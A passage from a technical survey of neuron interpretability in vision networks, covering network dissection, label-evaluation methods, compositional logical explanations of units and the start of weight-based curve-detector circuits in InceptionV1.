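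$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{o}{2-o}>0.04\quad\text{when}\quad o>\frac{0.08}{1.04}\approx 0.077$$

A unit can count as a wheel detector even if only 8% of its region falls on wheels and that region covers only 8% of the wheel pixels.

If each region covers 0.5% of the pixels, the 8% overlap that the cut-off requires is still about fifteen times what chance would produce, since a region placed at random would share only about 0.5% of its area with the other. The best score will be somewhat inflated, though, because it is chosen from several hundred labels. The score also depends on size. A region covering 0.5% of the pixels can't reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, even when it lies entirely inside the concept, because 0.5/12.5 is 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank. That makes the method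 safer for comparing networks than for deciding whether a single unit detects wheels.

### Parts and objects by layer

Bau and colleagues checked the labels that network dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. People had already described the units in short phrases, and a unit counted as interpretable if other raters accepted its phrase. For each interpretable unit, raters looked at 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted and voted on whether the label described most of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of network dissection, breaks the interpretable units down by type.

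| Layer | Units | Interpretable | Colour or texture | Part | Object | Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 0 | 22 | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 13 | 109 | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 17 | 127 | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 16 | 114 | 71% |

The remaining units respond to materials or scenes. A second group of raters accepted the human-written phrases for 91% of the units in conv5 and 82% in conv1, so the automatic labels come fairly close to the human ones in conv5 but fall well short in conv1. For the part units alone, raters accepted between 71% and 85% of the automatic labels, but no layer has more than 17 such units.

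The counts only loosely fit the sequence from edges to parts to objects. Later layers have fewer colour and texture units and more object units, but object units outnumber part units in every layer, and conv2 has 22 object units and no part units. Some of these object units may respond to things like sky or grass, which have no distinct parts. The training task also matters, since for a network that has to recognise kitchens, a stove is the part and the kitchen is the whole. Parts and textures can also be hard to tell apart. People described one unit in conv4 as a window detector, while its best label in Broden was "chequered".

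Part and object detectors both began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 training steps, so parts did not come before objects. Bau and colleagues also found no evidence that conv5 units started as texture detectors and later became part or object detectors. The training task had a clearer influence on which detectors appeared. A network trained to colour greyscale photographs ended up with almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colours to detect.

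### Rotating the units away

Scoring single units makes sense only if they differ from arbitrary combinations of units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found no difference in interpretability between units and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing all the units in a layer with mixtures of them that carry the same information.

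Two units are enough to explain the idea. Let $w$ be the response of a wheel unit and $g$ that of a window unit, and replace them with

$$r_1=\frac{w+g}{\sqrt2},\qquad r_2=\frac{g-w}{\sqrt2}$$

The new $r_1$ responds to both wheels and windows, so neither label suits it well. The replacement rotates the axes by 45 degrees and loses no information, because the next layer can recover the wheel response as $(r_1-r_2)/\sqrt2$ and the window response as $(r_1+r_2)/\sqrt2$.

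Bau and colleagues rotated all 256 units of conv5 at once, with a random rotation matrix $Q$. If the original network computes $h(f(x))$, where $f$ stands for the layers up to conv5 and $h$ for the layers above, then $h(Q^\top Qf(x))$ gives the same output for every picture. The number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, fell by 80% after the rotation and fell less after smaller rotations. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained with ImageNet and with a newer version of Places, and the number dropped in both. They also retrained the layers above a rotated representation from scratch and reached an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they did the same without the rotation.

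So training lines up the concepts in Broden with individual units far more often than with arbitrary directions. This doesn't show that units are the best directions, because the experiment compares them only with random mixtures of all 256 units, a weak baseline, and not with directions found by searching. The experiment also weakens any negative result from network dissection. The rotated network has a fifth as many unique detectors but recognises scenes exactly as well as before, so a layer in which few units match parts may still carry the same information in other directions, which the test of presence also counts.

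The same experiment also showed that judging detectors by eye can mislead. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most activated a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction had a lower IoU with the concept over the whole collection than the best single unit did.

### Looking for 105 parts

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) starts from the parts instead of the units. It tests how well units in AlexNet can detect each of 105 parts of 16 kinds of object from PASCAL-Part, one of the collections that Broden draws on. To make the task as easy as they reasonably could, the researchers used a version of AlexNet further trained to detect these objects, tested it on pictures from that training, and cropped the pictures to the right object. Units had to detect cows' heads, for example, only in pictures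 of cows.

The receptive field of a conv5 unit covers most of the object, so it is hard to tell from a strong response alone which part caused it. For every pair of unit and part, the researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicts a box for the part from the location of a peak in the activation map and the values around it. They counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.4. They scored each unit by average precision, on a scale to 100, which is high only if the unit finds most instances of the part and rarely responds strongly elsewhere. The best conv5 unit for each part averaged 19.0 with the regression and 6.1 without it.

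One unit may respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so the researchers also searched for good combinations of units with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate sets and keeps the more successful ones. The selected sets had about 19 units on average and raised the mean score to 24.2. Using all 256 units lowered it to 9.2 because irrelevant units added many false alarms.

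A part counted as found if its best set of units scored above 30, and 34 of the 105 parts did. Horses' torsos scored 72.3 and cats' heads 59.1, but horses' ears scored only 6.6 and people's feet 2.6. Large parts generally scored higher. If false alarms are ignored and a set only has to find half the instances of its part, the count rises to 71, which means many of the sets respond to other things as well as their part.

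Even 34 may be too high. With the regression, a single unit in the first layer scores 48.7 for horses' torsos, well above the standard, but it can't be detecting torsos because its filter is only 11 pixels wide. In a picture cropped to a horse, the torso is large and usually near the middle, and the regression can learn this with very little information from the unit. Without the regression, first-layer units scored zero on torsos. The scores for small parts such as wheels are more convincing, since a default box in the middle of the picture would miss them.

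The same study also measured the share of units that respond to any part, including parts that PASCAL-Part leaves out. For each of the 256 units in conv5 and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator looked at the ten pictures with the strongest responses and decided whether at least seven had the same thing highlighted. For a typical kind of object, 7% of the units responded to a part, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. Most of the others had no recognisable theme. The researchers also switched off one unit at a time and recorded how far the score for the object fell. Only about nine units made a clear difference for a given kind of object, but 40% of those were part detectors.

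### Do the two studies disagree?

People in the first study found 76% of the units in conv5 interpretable, whereas the annotators in the second found a theme in only about 20%. Much of the gap arises because the studies counted different things. Bau and colleagues gave a unit credit for any concept in a large and varied collection. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues considered one kind of object at a time, so a perfect detector for dogs' faces would probably not respond to bicycles, buses or bottles. Their 7% amounts to 18 units for each of 16 kinds of object, or 288 positive judgements spread over 256 units. That total could mean that every unit in the layer detects a part of something, or that the same 18 units detect parts of all 16 kinds of object and the other 238 detect none.

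The two studies hardly conflict about parts. Only 16 of the 256 conv5 units in the first study (6%) had a description that named a part. This is close to the second study's 7%, partly by luck, since the studies used different networks and ways of counting. But neither study found a layer full of part detectors.

The studies differ in how reliable a unit must be to count as a detector. Reaching an IoU of 0.04 over a whole collection of images is much easier than correctly boxing individual instances, with a penalty for false alarms. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues saw this effect in their own study, where annotators who looked only at the strongest responses identified 59 of the PASCAL-Part parts, compared with 34 using detection scores. They suggest that this is why Zeiler and Fergus, who looked at a few strong responses per unit, got the impression that units correspond to parts. Another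 reason, given the 40% figure, is that the units that matter most for recognising an object are much more likely than the rest to respond to its parts. On this evidence, many parts have AlexNet units that respond to them, but few units respond reliably to one part and to little else.

Some of those units responded to wheels on both cars and bicycles. The test of binding and reuse is meant to detect this kind of sharing, but the result doesn't show whether the network represents which object a wheel belongs to. Another unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect that it responds to a common stimulus that people don't recognise. That stimulus might be contact with the ground, because wheels, legs and paws all tend to be at the bottom of a cropped picture, but this is a guess and would need a separate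 test.

### Checking the labels

Both studies relied on people's judgements of the pictures that excite a unit most. Such judgements tend to be too high because raters never see pictures that fit the label but leave the unit inactive. If a unit responds only to bicycle wheels, for example, raters will accept the label "wheel" because they never see the car wheels it doesn't respond to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 ways of scoring labels have faults of this kind. It took the correct label for each unit and either removed it from half the pictures that had it or added it to random pictures until twice as many had it. A sound score should fall in both cases. The score based on a unit's strongest pictures never fell after the additions. IoU fell for nearly all units after the additions and for 94% of units after the deletions. Network dissection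 uses IoU, so its measure is sound, and its leniency comes from the cut-off.

Another check, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), gives each label to an image generator and compares the unit's responses to the generated pictures with its responses to ordinary ones. The main score is the probability that a generated picture excites the unit more than an ordinary one, so 0.5 means the label is no better than a guess. The paper tested three newer labelling methods on 50 units from each of six networks. MILAN, which uses a small language model to describe a unit's strongest pictures, had average scores from 0.44 to 0.65. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to find the word that best fits those pictures, had average scores from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which picks the label that best separates pictures by the unit's response, had average scores from 0.73 to 0.96. In a separate test on a small ResNet,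 labels were generally worse in the lower layers.

A high score in this check does not prove that a unit detects a part. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the scores used in CoSy often do not fall when half the correct labels are removed, so they favour labels that are too narrow. For example, generated pictures of wheels will strongly excite a unit that responds to wheels, plates and clocks, and "wheel" will look like an excellent description.

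Asking people about all the pictures, instead of only those that activate a unit most strongly, would avoid both faults, but raters make mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured an error rate of about 13% among paid raters. If 10 pictures in 10,000 contain a lizard, raters with that error rate will recognise about nine of them and wrongly report lizards in about 1,300 others. To deal with this, the researchers showed raters mainly the pictures that most affected the score, corrected for the biased selection, and weighed several answers against the prior probability that the concept was present. When they compared labelling methods on two vision models, the best descriptions were weighted sums of concepts, of the form "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which suggests that one word is often not enough to describe a unit.

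Labels also depend on the collection of pictures behind them. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a measured score can stray from the true one. For IoU computed over whole pictures, the error stays below

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of pictures in which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 100 such pictures and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.14, more than three times the cut-off in network dissection. It takes about 1,150 pictures to bring it down to 0.04. This is a worst case, and typical errors are smaller. Network dissection also counts pixels, but pixels from the same picture are not independent, so it gains less from their number than it might seem. Broden accepts labels with as few as ten pictures,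 and for those a score near 0.04 means little. To find out how stable a label is, Yan and colleagues repeat the labelling on random resamples of the pictures and report a set of plausible concepts for the unit instead of a single one.

A unit can also go without a label because nobody has annotated the part it responds to. The annotators in the PASCAL-Part study named 29 parts that the collection lacks, including the neck, shoulder and base of a bottle, which PASCAL-Part treats as a single body. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, have since outlined about 3,300 kinds of part across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, compared with 234 in Broden. They took the lists of parts from the Wikidata knowledge base where they could and otherwise asked volunteers which parts mattered to them. Their collection would give dissection many more part labels, but with only 100 pictures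 per category it would have the sampling problem that Yan and colleagues describe. The volunteers' role also shows that a list of parts is partly a matter of convention. A unit that responds to the lower half of a wheel would match nothing on such a list, although it might be just as useful for recognising bicycles.

### Labels in vision transformers

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied CLIP-Dissect to four vision transformers of the same size but with different training. One was trained on labelled pictures, and the others were DINOv2, CLIP and a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing patches. Colours dominated the labels in the first layer, textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated towards the last layer. The number of different concepts roughly doubled from the early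 to the late layers. A ResNet showed much the same trend. Convolution limits early units to small regions, but attention doesn't, so the shared trend suggests that receptive field size isn't the only cause of the progression from simple to complex features.

However, the study is of little use for studying parts. Its categories include "objects and machines" but none for parts. CLIP-Dissect also works with whole pictures, and a wheel unit and a car unit may well respond most to the same photographs. Outlines like Broden's can separate the two, because one unit's active region would cover the wheel and the other's would cover the car. Dorszewski and colleagues also kept only the units whose match with their label was above the layer's average. This leaves a similar number in every layer, so the study can't show whether some layers are easier to interpret than others.

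Another complication is that the labels cover the 768 outputs of each feed-forward block, not the 3,072 units inside it. These outputs are added directly to the residual stream, where there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful. Part detectors could therefore exist among the inner units, or as directions in activation space, without appearing among the labels.

Better training doesn't necessarily produce more part detectors. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses CLIP to label the units of two versions of ResNet50 and sorts the labels into categories that include animal parts. The more extensively trained version had more units for whole animals and fewer for their parts. Counting part units can't establish whether this version relies less on parts or represents them in combinations of units, which labelling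 units individually would miss.

### Why overlap cannot show assembly

An IoU score depends only on the unit's activation maps and the outlines that people drew, not on the network's weights. A car unit would get the same label and score whether it added up wheels and windows or relied on shiny paint, as long as the maps were the same. Finding a wheel unit in conv4 and a car unit in conv5 doesn't show that one feeds the other, because the weights between them could all be zero. This is a limit of the design, so better pictures, stricter cut-offs and more careful raters would only give stronger evidence that a unit responds to cars, without showing how it detects them.

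The scores also don't show whether a unit is sensitive to how parts are arranged. The toy units A and B respond identically to every upright car in full view, although one has a fixed layout and the other only counts parts.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues came closer to testing whether networks assemble objects from parts when they blacked out one part at a time and measured how far the network's score for the object fell. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows for buses. Units also tended to be better at detecting the parts that mattered more, with a correlation of 0.65. The network's score clearly depends on what is in those regions of the picture. But blacking out a wheel also removes input from every unit that responds to edges, dark rubber or shiny metal, and the size of a part alone had a correlation of 0.87 with the fall in the score. The wheel's pixels could affect the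 "car" score through the wheel unit or through other units, and finding out which requires examining the connections between them.

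## Describing a unit with a logical formula

Network dissection keeps only the best-matching label for a unit, even when the unit responds most strongly to both tennis courts and baseball fields. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead describe a unit with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These explanations are compositional in the sense that they combine labels, so they cannot describe how a unit assembles cars from wheels and windows.

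### Searching for the best formula

Each concept in Broden gives a pixel the value 1 if people assigned it that label, and 0 if they did not. The operators combine these values one pixel at a time:

$$(L_1\text{ AND }L_2)(p)=\min\big(L_1(p),L_2(p)\big)$$

$$(L_1\text{ OR }L_2)(p)=\max\big(L_1(p),L_2(p)\big),\qquad (\text{NOT }L)(p)=1-L(p)$$

Here $p$ is a pixel, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are single concepts or shorter formulas. Like a single label, a formula marks a region in each picture, and Mu and Andreas score it the same way, by its IoU with the region where the unit's response is in its top 0.5%. If formulas are limited to one concept, the method is the same as network dissection.

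They applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Their annotated pictures contain 1,105 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts and colours. Three different concepts in a row, with OR, AND or AND NOT at each of the two joints, already allow

$$1105\times1104\times1103\times3^2\approx1.2\times10^{10}$$

formulas, far too many to score one by one. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which follows up only the most promising candidates. It scores every single concept and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of the ten with every concept and every operator, which gives about 33,000 new formulas, and again keeps the ten best. The process repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length. The weakness of beam search is that it can't go back on an early choice. If two concepts describe a unit well only in combination,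 and neither is among the ten best by itself, the search never scores the pair.

### From "bullring" to sports fields

Unit 106 evidently responds to sports fields in general, but its best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and one with ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, batter's boxes, baseball fields and stadiums, and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts, and it excludes football fields and railings. "Bullring" was only the member of this group that overlapped best with the unit, but the label looks plausible on its own because a network that recognises scenes might well have a unit for bullrings.

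The mean score over all 512 units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Allowing more than ten concepts raised the score little.

Mu and Andreas then examined 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. Among the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words belong together, such as names of towers or things found in bathrooms. For another 28, the words look unrelated but the pictures share something visible. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, belongs to a unit that responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The other 10 respond to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

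The rails unit matters for the test of presence because it detects a part, but its formula lists wholes that contain rails, such as cradles, buses and fire escapes, since nobody had outlined the rails themselves. In a collection without wheel labels, a wheel detector might likewise get the formula "car OR bicycle OR pram", and a reader could easily mistake it for a polysemantic unit. Some of the 31% may therefore respond to a part or pattern that the researchers did not recognise. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because people are good at finding a theme in a list. Mu and Andreas describe unit 27 as responding to "dome-like things", although its formula includes cockpits, waves, viaducts and dams. The 69/31 split is best read as a rough estimate that depends on who judges the units.

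### How much comes from length alone

Some of the rise in score is automatic. A search that allows up to ten concepts also includes every one-concept formula, so the best possible score cannot fall as the limit rises. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*.

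The arithmetic shows how easily this happens. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, split the score into parts that amount to

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{I}{N+E}$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels on which the unit is active, $I$ is how many of them the formula covers, and $E$ is the number of inactive pixels that it covers by mistake. Suppose that OR adds a concept that covers $i$ more active pixels and $e$ more inactive ones. The score goes up whenever

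$$\frac{I+i}{N+E+e}>\frac{I}{N+E},\quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad \frac{i}{e}>\mathrm{IoU}$$

To raise a score of 0.059, a new concept needs to add only about 59 active pixels for every 1,000 inactive ones, so about 94% of the pixels it adds can be inactive. This is still about eleven times better than chance, since the unit is active on only 0.5% of all pixels, but the search has more than a thousand concepts to try. The score also doesn't depend on whether the new concept is related to the ones already in the formula. La Rosa and Gilpin note that their estimate of the best reachable score would approach 1 if formulas could be any length.

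Mu and Andreas list formulas for individual units, and these show how uneven the gains are.

| Unit | Theme found by hand | One concept | Up to three | Up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | sports fields | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | screens | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 |
| 0 | bars and counters | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 16 | none (gyms, windmills and others) | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| 34 | none (beds and shelves) | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.034 |

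The scores of unit 106 and the polysemantic unit 16 both more than triple, so a large gain doesn't distinguish a unit with one broad theme from a unit with several unrelated ones. For unit 0, nearly all the gain comes from the first three concepts. Some later terms have no effect. For example, the formula for unit 7 begins with "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field" and then adds "vineyard" again.

Longer formulas also make units look more distinct. With one concept per unit, only 42% of the labels were unique, and "pool table" was the best label for 15 units. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are specialised. But there are billions of three-concept formulas, so two units that differ only slightly will usually get different formulas.

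There is some evidence that some of the extra terms are informative. Mu and Andreas found that the network was more accurate on inputs that activated units with higher-scoring formulas (a correlation of 0.31). The correlation grew stronger as the formulas grew longer, which would be surprising if the added concepts only fitted noise. Even so, a mean score of 0.099 is low. If a formula's region and the unit's region were equally large, 18% of each would overlap the other, compared with 11% at the single-concept score of 0.059. The 68% rise in score probably overstates how much more the formulas explain, but for a unit like 106 the list of concepts is informative whatever its score.

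### Why "wheel AND window" marks nothing

Suppose a picture shows a car, a bicycle and a house. The car covers 60 pixels, of which 12 are wheel, 10 are window and 38 are the rest of the body. The bicycle's wheels cover another 12 pixels, and the house's windows cover 30. A unit is active on exactly the 60 pixels of the car, because it detects windows above wheels there.

| Formula | Pixels marked | IoU with the unit |
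|---|---|---|
| wheel AND window | 0 | 0 |
| wheel OR window | 12 + 10 + 12 + 30 = 64 | 22/102 ≈ 0.22 |
| (wheel OR window) AND car | 22 | 22/60 ≈ 0.37 |
| car | 60 | 1 |

The first formula, "wheel AND window", marks no pixels because no pixel is both. The car unit needs both parts, but in different places, and AND compares labels only at the same place. The search would return "car", which doesn't explain how the unit detects a car.

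The formula "wheel OR window" would be more misleading. Read literally, it describes a unit that responds to either part alone, whereas the unit in the example needs both together. The same formula could also describe a polysemantic unit that has nothing to do with cars.

La Rosa and Gilpin's analysis of the operators generalizes this point. When two labels never share a pixel, AND gives an empty region and AND NOT leaves the first label unchanged, so only OR produces anything new. Separate parts of an object don't share pixels, except in cases such as a handle on a door, where one part lies inside another. A formula can only list non-overlapping parts. Combining labels logically therefore differs from composing an object from its parts, and a high score for a formula is not evidence that a unit responds to how parts are assembled or arranged.

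A convolutional detector may not be active at the locations of the parts it detects. If a filter has weights for windows in its upper row and wheels in its lower row, its output is highest when it is centred between them, which on a car is at the door. A unit whose top 0.5% of responses lay at such points would be labelled "door", even though it took no input from a door detector.

AND is more useful between labels from different categories, because one pixel can be both "wheel" and "car". The formula "wheel AND car" marks the wheels of cars but not those of bicycles, so it could help with the test of binding and reuse by showing whether a unit responds to wheels in general or only to those of one vehicle. It would not show that the network computes which wheel belongs to which vehicle, since that information comes from the annotators.

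Some of the formulas Mu and Andreas found are of this type. Two units share "living room AND (sofa OR cushion)", and four share "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)". A scene label covers every pixel of its picture, so the AND in the first formula only limits the sofas and cushions to those in living rooms, without specifying where they stand. These formulas may look like descriptions of parts and wholes because, in a network that recognises scenes, a sofa is in a sense part of a living room. A unit with the first formula might take the rest of the room into account, or it might only respond to a style of upholstery that is common in living rooms.

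### Weaker responses, broader concepts and new vocabularies

The top 0.5% of activations are a small part of a unit's behavior, and weaker responses could help show which features it combines. For instance, if the threshold of toy unit A is lowered to 1, the unit gives 2 for a complete car and 1 for a bicycle. A formula for its strongest responses would be "car", while one for its weaker responses would include bicycles, which suggests that wheels contribute.

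La Rosa and colleagues group a unit's non-zero activations into clusters by size and search for a separate formula for each cluster. They find "unspecialized activations", which don't align with any particular concept, and "progressive specialization", in which the concepts become more specific as the activation rises.

IoU scores are hard to compare between activation ranges. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, divided the activations of a scene-trained ResNet-18 into five ranges. With human labels, the mean IoU was 0.219 in the lowest range and 0.070 in the highest. But the lowest range is the least informative, because the search often returns a default concept there, such as "building".

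For this reason, La Rosa and colleagues recommend using several measures together. One of them, label masking, hides everything in the picture except the region the formula marks and checks whether the unit's activation pattern stays the same. This could expose the false "door" label, because the unit should stop responding once the window above and the wheel below are hidden. Unlike IoU, label masking changes the picture, so it tests whether the labelled region is enough to produce the response.

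Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the concepts instead, using WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of which others. They formed the region for "animal" by merging the regions for dogs, cats and all other labelled animals, and so turned 672 object labels into 1,177 concepts. A single broad concept can then replace a long chain of ORs, which shortens the formula. But the hierarchy they used covers only kinds, so it doesn't link a cat to its paws. Merging regions according to a hierarchy of parts wouldn't help much either, since the union of a car's wheels, windows, doors and other parts is just the region of the car.

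La Rosa and Gilpin's 2025 paper replaces human outlines with those from a segmentation model that can outline whatever a user names, so researchers can look for parts that no collection has annotated. On the scene network, the formulas scored about as well as those based on human labels, averaging 0.079 in the highest range compared with 0.070, but the two methods agreed on only 56% of the concepts in that range. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. In other cases, the unit seemed to respond to a pattern that neither vocabulary had a term for.

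They also studied a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish bird species. A vocabulary limited to bird parts showed which body parts unit 19 responded to, and a second vocabulary showed which species and colours it responded to most. The bird pictures had no suitable outlines drawn by people, so they probed the same network with labelled scenes to compare their method with one based on human labels. One strange result was that "pool table" was among the concepts that aligned best with the bird network's units, with an IoU of 0.328, against a mean of 0.052 in the same range. Pool tables had nothing to do with the network's training, so a unit can match a concept well even if that concept played no part in what the network learned.

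### What the beam search missed

Until recently, nobody knew how far beam search fell short of the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) measured this gap for formulas with up to three concepts. Their algorithm calculates upper and lower bounds on the score each partial formula could still reach and discards any whose upper bound is below another's lower bound, so the formula left at the end is the best in the space. On Broden, where labels often overlap, the search took about an hour and a half per unit for a ResNet-18, roughly as long as the original beam search.

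Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in the ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet, another convolutional network. Slides by La Rosa and Gilpin on the same work give 26% for EfficientViT, a compact vision transformer. The best formulas scored only slightly higher than the ones beam search found. For the affected ResNet units, the mean score rose from 0.073 to 0.077, so better searching would barely change the average results that Mu and Andreas reported.

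The individual formulas changed more. In most of the affected cases, the best formula contained different concepts, often joined by AND or AND NOT. In others, the concepts and the score stayed the same and only the logic differed. For example, beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to mean that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, although none of the pictures shows a ball pit in a dining room. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which marks exactly the same pixels without the unsupported exclusion.

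### Formulas for parts in relation

A formula about how parts are arranged needs an operator that depends on more than a single pixel. Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for future work. Researchers have since tried the connectors WITH and CLOSE TO, which, unlike AND, can require two separate parts. "Window WITH wheel" marks windows in any picture that also contains a wheel, and "window CLOSE TO wheel" marks only windows within about two cells of a wheel on the unit's activation map.

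However, neither connector specifies direction. The windows of an upside-down car are still close to its wheels, so CLOSE TO can't distinguish unit A, which requires the parts to be in their places, from unit B, which only counts them. CLOSE TO is also a loose requirement. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, where the activation map has 7 × 7 cells, the neighbourhood it searches can cover 21 of the 49.

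A connector with a direction is easy to define. "Window ABOVE wheel" could mark each window pixel that has a wheel somewhere below it. Choosing the pictures is harder. Cars in ordinary photographs are nearly always upright, so "window ABOVE wheel" and "window CLOSE TO wheel" would mark almost the same pixels and, as with the ball pits, the data would give no reason to prefer either formula. Telling the two formulas apart would require pictures of overturned or rearranged cars.

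The unit that is active on the door would need a different operator again. Its formula would have to mark a pixel because there is a window above it and a wheel below it, even though the pixel itself belongs to neither. La Rosa and Gilpin's guarantee doesn't cover such operators, because their method assumes that no operator can turn two 0s into a 1. In their slides, they list dropping this assumption as future work.

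Massidda and Bacciu's approach could be adapted to test assembly. They look for groups of units or directions in successive layers whose concepts are similar according to WordNet, and call these groups circuits. One circuit in AlexNet had 27 units for six kinds of clothing. Switching it off lowered the network's accuracy on clothing shops by 8 percentage points, compared with 5 when they switched off only the units for jerseys, the circuit's most common concept.

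They also calculated whether strengthening a learned direction would increase the response of a later one. In a ResNet-18, strengthening a direction for vertebrates increased the response of a later direction for placental mammals at about 87% of the pixels that showed such mammals. When they randomised the concepts, the average influence was zero.

These links connect related kinds of thing, but the same calculation could link parts to wholes if the rule were "is part of" instead of "is similar to". Researchers could then measure whether strengthening a wheel direction increases the response of a later car direction. An increase would be evidence that the network combines parts into a whole, but not that their arrangement matters, because the calculation strengthens the wheel direction at every position in the picture. Testing whether a car unit depends on wheels being at the bottom requires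 examining the separate cells of the filter that connects the wheel direction to the car unit.

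## Reading curve, dog-head and car detectors from the weights

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can look up the grid of weights that connects a wheel unit to a car unit, but interpreting the grid requires knowing what each unit responds to. In 2020 and 2021, researchers centred on OpenAI did this work for much of InceptionV1 and published the results in a series of articles called the Circuits thread. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe the work as understanding the units, then the weights between them. At that point the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers.

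### Ten units for curves

Olah and colleagues most closely studied ten curve detectors in mixed3b, the network's fifth convolutional layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, most strongly at one orientation. They give seven arguments that these units detect curves. Images optimised to activate the units show curves, photographs that strongly activate them contain curves, and drawn curves activate them more than other drawn shapes do. Cammarata applied these methods to unit 3b:379.

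The group also used drawings to help distinguish curves from similar shapes, starting with angles and gradually rounding them into arcs. An angle somewhat excited a curve unit when one arm lay along the unit's preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder.

The fourth argument comes from rotating images. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one curve unit, its response faded and the response of the unit for the next orientation rose. The ten units divide the circle of orientations unevenly, with two wide gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. Some "double curve" units, which respond to two orientations, help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later found more of the family with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.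 Several of these features respond to curves at orientations for which no single unit exists, so reading only the weights of single units would miss part of the family.

The units are not perfectly selective. Unit 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. When cases are weighted by response strength, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The group attributed much of the rest to noisy pictures and to faint curves that the person sorting the pictures had missed.

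The other three arguments come from the connections. The weights into a curve unit form a recognisable method for detecting curves, later units use the curve unit's output where a curve would be useful, and a person can use the same method to write a working curve detector by hand.

### The arc in the grid

Layer mixed3a, just before mixed3b, contains early curve detectors, which are less selective than the curve detectors in mixed3b. The weights from an early detector to a curve unit in mixed3b form a 5 × 5 grid. If both units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc of that orientation, with small negative or zero weights around it. The curve unit therefore responds when short pieces of curve follow one another along the arc, each roughly tangent to it. If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

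A simplified grid with invented numbers shows what this achieves. For a unit that prefers the top of a circle, let the weights from the early detector of the same orientation be

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\1&0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and let the weights from the opposite detector be $-S$. If $e$ and $o$ are the two detectors' activation maps, the curve unit's sum is

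$$z=\sum_{i,j}S(i,j)\,\big[e(i,j)-o(i,j)\big]$$

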